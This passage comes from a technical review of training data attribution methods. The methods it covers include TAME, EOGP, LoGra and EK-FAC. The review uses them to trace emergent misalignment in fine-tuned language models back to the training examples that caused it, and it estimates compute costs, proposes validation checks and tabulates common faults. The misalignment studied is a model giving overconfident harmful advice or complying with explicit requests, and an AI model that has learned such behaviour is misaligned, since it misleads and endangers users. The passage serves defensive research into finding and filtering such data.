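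In the direction's top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refused, so the pairs closely resembled the behaviour. Activation methods also did well for Kowal and colleagues when the data resembled the behaviour. Gradients are the safer choice when it doesn't, as with insecure code or wrong arithmetic.

### Scoring tokens with forward passes

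TAME, the token-scoring method of Masud and Parvez, also needs no backward pass, but it requires an adapter that has already learned the bad behaviour. Leaving the highest-scoring tokens out of the loss almost eliminated misalignment in two small models (see the previous section).

TAME scores individual tokens, so it can also show which words contribute most to the effect. In Llama, medical terms made up 2.9% of the text but received only 0.44% of the total score among the top 1% of tokens. Words that express certainty or play down risk, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", were overrepresented by a factor of 2.4. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that influential examples tend to be overconfident.

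The certainty words may score highly partly because they are hard to predict, since fine-tuning can greatly raise the probability of an unlikely token. They were still overrepresented in Llama when compared with tokens of similar rarity, typically by a factor of about 1.9. In Qwen the factor was only 1.1, so rarity explains most of the effect there.

Leaving out the top tokens also raised the small Llama model's perplexity 3.7-fold on certainty words and 1.3-fold on medical terms, compared with leaving out random tokens. The model therefore still learned much of the medical content, even though its misalignment almost disappeared. Some of the difference in perplexity is automatic, because the mask removed the training signal for the words it targeted.

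TAME's scores agreed fairly well between model families, with a correlation of 0.72 between Llama and Qwen. Scores from the 8-billion-parameter Llama also worked as a mask for a 1-billion-parameter one. This looks like better transfer than Paulo and colleagues found, but much of it could come from how improbable each token was before fine-tuning. Llama's scores have a correlation of 0.68 with that improbability, and different language models tend to assign low probability to the same tokens.

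### The missing comparison with uncompressed gradients

None of these studies measured how much compression weakens a ranking, because each used one set of gradient features and none retrained on the same data after filtering with full gradients.

| Study | Gradients cover | Numbers kept per example |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Rank-32 adapter | about 57,000 |
| Reddy and colleagues | Last four blocks | about 1,800 |
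| Goodfire | Rank-128 adapter | 8,192 per checkpoint |
| Kowal and colleagues | Attention layers | no projection |

Comparing the rows doesn't help, because the studies also differ in data, query, model and test. For example, Goodfire's gradient scores may have done worse than activations because 8,192 numbers were too few, because the adapter was a poor stand-in for the full model, or because the behaviour suited activations. The near-tie between cosine and EK-FAC is also hard to interpret, because Paulo and colleagues describe the projection alongside the cosine but don't specify whether the EK-FAC scores used it. If those scores didn't, the near-tie would suggest that compression did little harm, though curvature correction could have hidden a loss.

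Two published measurements come close to a retraining test on data that causes misalignment. Heo and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning data in their comparison with EK-FAC and didn't retrain the larger models. Kowal and colleagues checked how influence scores changed when they used only every fifth or sixth layer. The correlation with the scores from all layers was usually above 0.9 but fell to 0.6–0.7 for medical advice and wrong mathematics. Skipping layers can alter a ranking considerably on this kind of data, but they didn't retrain to find out whether the altered ranking was worse.

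The agreement between Paulo and colleagues' fine-tuning runs gives a rough upper limit on the noise from projection. If projection errors are independent from run to run, as they would be with a new random matrix each time, projection noise can account for at most the disagreement between runs. Scores from different runs have correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so projection noise would make up at most 15 to 25% of their variance, and the compressed scores would have a correlation of at least 0.87 with scores free of this noise.

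If the effect of removing examples is proportional to their average score, eliminating that noise would turn a 5-point reduction in misalignment into at most 5.8 points. The limit would be higher if the runs shared a projection matrix, because some errors would then repeat across runs. The limit also doesn't account for information that every run loses, such as the part of the full gradient that a rank-32 adapter can't express. But it suggests that projecting to more numbers wouldn't make this filter much stronger.

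Even an exact ranking may not help remove some behaviours. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to remove several broad behaviours a model had acquired in fine-tuning. Filtering worked on a test case of emergent misalignment with a known source of bad data. For the other behaviours, removing the top-ranked documents was generally no better than removing random ones, whichever attribution method produced the ranking. Many of those behaviours came back even when the model trained on only a narrow slice of the data. When many parts of a dataset can each produce a behaviour, removing a few top-ranked examples leaves many others that can produce it.

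## Sizing a run and checking its scores

How much an investigator needs to compress gradients depends on the size of each gradient and how many new queries will follow. A set of 6,000 examples with a trained adapter may need no compression, while a mixture of 939,343 examples with a fully fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model requires it.

### 6,000 examples and a trained adapter

The table's figures are for the same model with 477 layers of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, with the adapter gradients stored uncompressed in half precision. The last column is based on a drive that reads 3 GB per second, about the speed in Li and colleagues' GPT-2 test.

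| Adapter rank | One example | 6,000 examples | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 MB | 47 GB | 16 seconds |
| 8 | 63 MB | 375 GB | 2 minutes |
| 32 | 250 MB | 1.5 TB | 8 minutes |
| 64 | 500 MB | 3.0 TB | 17 minutes |

Recomputing the gradients takes about ten minutes. Heo and colleagues needed 0.0999 seconds per example to compute, compress and save features for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on one B200, using documents of about 500 tokens. Adapter gradients should take no longer. At these speeds, a gradient larger than about 300 MB takes longer to read than to recompute, so saving uncompressed gradients is worthwhile at rank 1 or 8, barely worthwhile at rank 32 and pointless at rank 64.

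With a single query, the investigator can score the gradients as they are computed, at any of these ranks, without storing them. At rank 32, even 44 separate query gradients take up only 11 GB. Projection becomes useful when more queries will arrive later. At 256 numbers per module, as in Paulo and colleagues' experiments, the features of all 6,000 examples take up 0.7 GB. The investigator can run one uncompressed pass to see what the projection lost.

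A small dataset also allows an exact curvature correction. Let $G$ be the matrix whose rows are the $n$ training gradients, and take $G^\top G/n$ as the curvature. The scores of all the examples are then

$$G\left(\tfrac{1}{n}G^\top G+\lambda I\right)^{-1}q = \left(\tfrac{1}{n}GG^\top+\lambda I\right)^{-1}Gq$$

Hu, Hu and colleagues use the same identity in their proofs. The matrix on the left has a row for every parameter, but the one on the right has a row for every example, so for 6,000 examples it needs only 144 MB in single precision. Its entries are dot products between training gradients, which the software can sum one layer at a time. At rank 32, one layer's gradients take up 3.1 GB and fit easily on a graphics processor, although all 1.5 TB of gradients must be on disk during the computation. Unlike EK-FAC, this correction includes interactions between layers.

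### 939,343 examples and a 32-billion-parameter model

This is the size of Tulu 3, the instruction dataset that Reddy and colleagues filtered. EOGP's published figures for OLMo 2 32B are 115.6 KB and 0.247 seconds per example on one B200. Multiplying by 939,343 gives 109 GB of features and 64 hours of processor time. Uncompressed gradients would take up 59 PB. The same calculation for the smaller OLMo 2 models gives:

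| Model | Uncompressed gradients | EOGP features | Shared PCA matrices | Time on one B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.0 PB | 27 GB | 120 GB | 15 hours |
| 7B | 12.2 PB | 54 GB | 241 GB | 26 hours |
| 13B | 23.8 PB | 68 GB | 301 GB | 38 hours |
| 32B | 58.6 PB | 109 GB | 481 GB | 64 hours |

The 32B store therefore needs about 590 GB in total. Keeping 256 signs per module instead of 2,048 reduces this to about 74 GB but loses some accuracy.

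The investigator also needs temporary space for EOGP's intermediate coordinates. At 235 MB per example, they would take up 221 TB for the whole dataset. Heo and colleagues process about 11,000 documents at a time, which needs only 2.6 TB.

The 64-hour estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Its timing for the gradient step comes from only 40 documents averaging 500 tokens, so a dataset with longer conversations will take longer. The estimate also leaves out the curvature fit. If that fit uses 10,000 conversations and runs at the same speed, the curvature and PCA steps together add two to three hours. Eight processors could finish the store in a working day, because each can handle a separate part of the dataset.

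LoGra, with about the same number of coordinates in half precision, would need 1.7 TB and 73 hours. It avoids the large PCA matrices but takes almost three times as much space as EOGP.

### What the checks take

The next table gives estimated processor time for each check, assuming one epoch of training takes as long as computing the features. These estimates exclude the time to sample and judge answers.

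| Check | 6,000 examples, 7B | 939,343 examples, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores for 300 examples | 30 seconds | 1 minute |
| A new projection of 2,000 examples | 3 minutes | 8 minutes |
| One more training run, then scoring | 20 minutes | 129 hours |
| Planted examples: one training run, then scoring | 20 minutes | 129 hours |
| Removing a fifth and retraining, 36 runs | 5 hours | 1,855 hours |

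For the small dataset, even the last check can be done in an afternoon, so there is little reason to skip it. For the large one, the first two checks take almost no compute, but the others need planning.

### Exact scores on a sample

The first check compares compressed scores with exact ones, computed from uncompressed gradients, for perhaps 200 random examples and, separately, for the 100 examples with the highest compressed scores. In the random group, a rank correlation of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.015, which is precise enough to reveal a serious loss of accuracy.

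A good overall correlation can hide large errors among the top-ranked examples, so they need a separate check. If compressed and exact scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the two rankings share about 75% of their top fifth and 58% of their top 20 out of 1,000, but only a third of their top 20 out of 939,343. Heo and colleagues tested EOGP on 1,000 candidates, so its agreement near the top is probably lower on a full dataset. This matters more for someone who wants to read the 20 most influential examples than for someone who wants to remove a fifth of the dataset.

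Calculating the correlation for each query before averaging is also best. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on LoRA-tuned versions of seven models. Gradient similarity and Hessian-corrected scores had almost no rank correlation with each other on average. Yet one method's scores predicted well which of two random examples the other would rank higher. They conclude that a low rank correlation doesn't rule out using one method in place of another.

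That conclusion is risky for filtering. If $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, two rankings put a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of pairs in the same order, so a correlation of zero means they agree on only half. But Schoenegger and Roth's predictor fits a weight for each query that can be negative, so an exactly reversed ranking counts as perfectly predictable. High predictability with an average correlation near zero suggests that the rankings agree for some queries and are reversed for others. An investigator who swapped one method for the other would then sometimes remove examples from the wrong end of the ranking.

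### New projections and new answers

Comparing scores computed with two different random seeds for the projection shows how much noise the projection adds, without requiring any exact scores. If the two projections have independent errors and their scores correlate at $r$, each set of scores correlates with the exact scores at about $\sqrt r$. A correlation of 0.81 between seeds therefore implies a correlation of about 0.9 with the exact scores.

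The same number helps to choose the projection dimension $k$. The ratio of noise to signal is $(1-r)/r$, which is proportional to $1/k$. If $r$ is 0.5, quadrupling $k$ should raise it to 0.8. If $r$ doesn't rise, the number of coordinates is not the main problem, and the damping is worth checking next.

Comparing scores across seeds doesn't reveal errors that are the same for every seed. EOGP's PCA drops the same directions every time, and LoRIF keeps only the strongest component of each gradient regardless of the seed. Published comparisons rarely include this check. Heo and colleagues, for example, tested LoGra and LoRIF with a single projection for each setting.

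Sampled answers are another source of noise. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) traces behaviours learned in reinforcement learning to answers the model generated during training. For one model, a score based on gradient direction separated relevant from irrelevant answers with an AUC of 0.624. With a fresh set of answers from the same checkpoint, the AUC was 0.526, no longer distinguishable from chance.

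The investigator should therefore also rebuild the query from new answers. The choice of questions may matter less. Paulo and colleagues built separate queries from questions about personal advice, the model's worldview, and safety. Each query's ranking predicted misalignment on the other two groups of questions nearly as well as on its own.

### Other training runs

Next, the investigator can fine-tune the model again with a different training seed and compare the scores. Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, which are a reasonable benchmark for bad advice. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which attributes the behaviour of models for tabular data to synthetic training tasks, reports similar stability across seeds and checkpoints, at 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK.

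Summing the scores of tasks from the same generating process raised these figures to 0.91, 0.84 and 0.84. Similar examples can substitute for one another, so their individual ranks may change between runs while their group's rank stays the same. If individual ranks are unstable, a developer could score groups, such as all answers on one topic or from one source.

Before comparing scores, it is worth checking that the second model behaves like the first. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, three runs with identical settings learned the target behaviour at strengths of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7.

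### Planted examples

An investigator can test the whole procedure, including the query, by planting examples whose effect is known. In a dataset of bad advice, the investigator could add 100 harmless answers of the same length and style before training, then check whether they rank near the bottom. With 100 planted examples among 6,000, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.03, which is small enough to distinguish a working ranking from a random one.

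Quirke and colleagues include a generator of invented facts in Bergson as a basic test of the software. The library uses each fact as a query and measures how highly the documents that support it rank. A method that fails this test is probably set up incorrectly, but passing is little evidence that the method works for a behaviour as diffuse as misalignment.

The planted test has to use the same kind of query as the real investigation. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to test how well gradient dot products find unsafe training examples. It scored them by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The table compares queries built from reference answers with those built from the model's own unsafe answers.

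| Test set | Reference answers | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.084 | 0.210 |
| XSTest-response | 0.483 | 0.006 |
| JailBreakBench | 0.999 | 0.004 |

On two of the three sets, detection collapsed when the query used the model's own answers. A planted test with reference answers could therefore succeed even if the real query, built from sampled misaligned answers, fails. *DATE-LM* attributes the drop to noise in the gradients of sampled answers. The signed weights in Paulo and colleagues' query may reduce that noise, and a planted test with sampled answers would show whether they reduce it enough.

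### Removal beside a random control

Only retraining shows whether the top-ranked examples matter to the finished model. The 36 runs in the table of checks cover three conditions, in which the top fifth, the bottom fifth or a random fifth of the examples is removed. Each condition gets 12 runs, following the number of seeds that Paulo and colleagues used.

For the large dataset, a developer could limit the test to three runs with the top-ranked examples removed and three with random examples removed, which would take about 309 processor-hours. This should be enough to detect a large effect but could miss one of a few percentage points. Using a smaller model or a sample of the data would take less time, though the ranking may work differently in those cases.

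The random control should have as many answer tokens removed as the filtered dataset. If the top-scored answers are 50% longer than average, removing a random fifth of the examples leaves more training text than removing the top-scored fifth, and part of the difference between the two models could come from the amount of training.

### Agreement with EK-FAC in place of retraining

When retraining takes too long, researchers usually check agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC scores instead. Heo and colleagues tested this substitute on GPT-2, using 25 combinations of compression method and storage budget, plus three uncompressed methods. For each, they measured agreement with EK-FAC in two ways and compared it with the LDS from 100 retrained models.

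The correlation of 0.95 given earlier is between the LDS and NDCG@20, which measures how many of EK-FAC's top 20 examples a method also places in its top 20, giving more weight to the highest places. The LDS had a lower correlation, 0.84, with rank correlation over all the examples, so NDCG@20 is the better choice if only one of the two measures is computed.

These correlations probably overstate how well agreement can separate two good methods. The 28 points cover storage budgets from 12 KB to 1,536 KB, and more storage tends to improve both agreement and LDS. That alone produces a high correlation, even if agreement can't distinguish two methods with the same storage. All the points also come from one small model and ordinary text, so they don't show that the relationship holds for misalignment.

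Agreement with EK-FAC is useful for deciding how far to compress EK-FAC, but it can't identify a better method, because EK-FAC's scores have errors of their own. In Quirke and colleagues' GPT-2 test, MAGIC's scores were almost perfect, so their correlation with EK-FAC's should be close to EK-FAC's own LDS, about 0.26. Ranking methods by agreement with EK-FAC would therefore place MAGIC, the best method, among the worst.

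A method's agreement with EK-FAC depends on how EK-FAC is implemented. Sindlinger and colleagues compared several ways of applying EK-FAC-style curvature on only 16 query pairs. Replacing EK-FAC with the simpler K-FAC hardly changed the scores, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. Methods that store projected gradients also agreed closely with each other, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. But they correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with a version that approximates each query gradient at rank 32, as Grosse and colleagues do.

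The rank-32 version still found the right kind of sentence at most 6 percentage points less often than the best alternative. So a version can be useful for finding relevant text even if its rank correlation with another version is low. But because the correlation can be low, anyone reporting a fidelity test needs to state which version supplied the reference scores.

### What influence scores respond to

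Sindlinger and colleagues show why it is difficult to check scores by reading the top-ranked examples to see whether they make sense. They could identify the sentences from which their models had learned each grammatical construction or fact, so they could count how many of the ten top-ranked sentences contained it.

| What the query tested | Best share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" against "there are all cars" | 86% |
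| Word order in questions | 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| "Himself" against "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

Many of the other sentences were less directly related. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model predict "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten results in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some results contained only the relation, such as "capital of", with a different answer or no entity.

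Scores also depended heavily on particular words. When a retrieved sentence contained the right construction, it usually contained the same version as the query. For the "anymore" type, only about 30% of such sentences used a different word from the query, and for reflexives, fewer than 3% did. BM25, the keyword search, found the reflexives perfectly.

Subtracting the score for an incorrect sentence from the score for the correct one was essential for reflexives and the "anymore" type, but made little difference for the rest. This supports Paulo and colleagues' choice to contrast aligned and misaligned answers in their query.

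It is less clear whether the indirect sentences taught the model anything. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't retrain without them, so some may have scored highly only because they resemble the query. They also used one training seed and GPT-2-type models. Schoenegger and Roth similarly found that, in instruction data, refusals and statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date were often neighbours in gradient space despite having unrelated content. Whether the top ten examples look sensible is therefore weak evidence for or against a ranking.

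### Faults and their signs

Most of the faults below produce a complete ranking with no error message. As a baseline for the second row, the top 20s of two unrelated rankings of 6,000 examples would share only 0.07 examples on average, so even two or three shared examples need an explanation.

| Fault | Sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Length dominates | Top examples are far longer than average, or far shorter if the loss is an average over tokens | Scale gradients to unit length, then check that short fragments haven't taken over |
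| The same examples top every query | Unrelated queries share many of their top 20 | Use cosine similarity, a curvature correction or a contrasting query |
| Adapter gradients vanish | Every value for $A$ is zero because $B$ is zero, or many values are zero because half precision rounds them down | Train the adapter first, and save in a format with a wider range |
| The store comes from another checkpoint | Recomputed features of a few examples differ from the stored ones | Rebuild the store from the model under investigation |
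| The query uses a different projection seed | An example's stored and recomputed features have a cosine near zero | Save the seed with the store |
| Dropout is still on | The same example gives a different gradient on each pass | Switch the model to evaluation mode |
| The sign is reversed | Planted bad examples have an AUC well below 0.5 | Check the sign of the query and of the influence formula |
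| Damping is too light | Corrected scores change with the projection seed, but plain dot products hardly do | Raise the damping or the projection dimension |
| Format dominates | Top examples share the query's language or layout but not its behaviour | Contrast aligned and misaligned answers in the same format |
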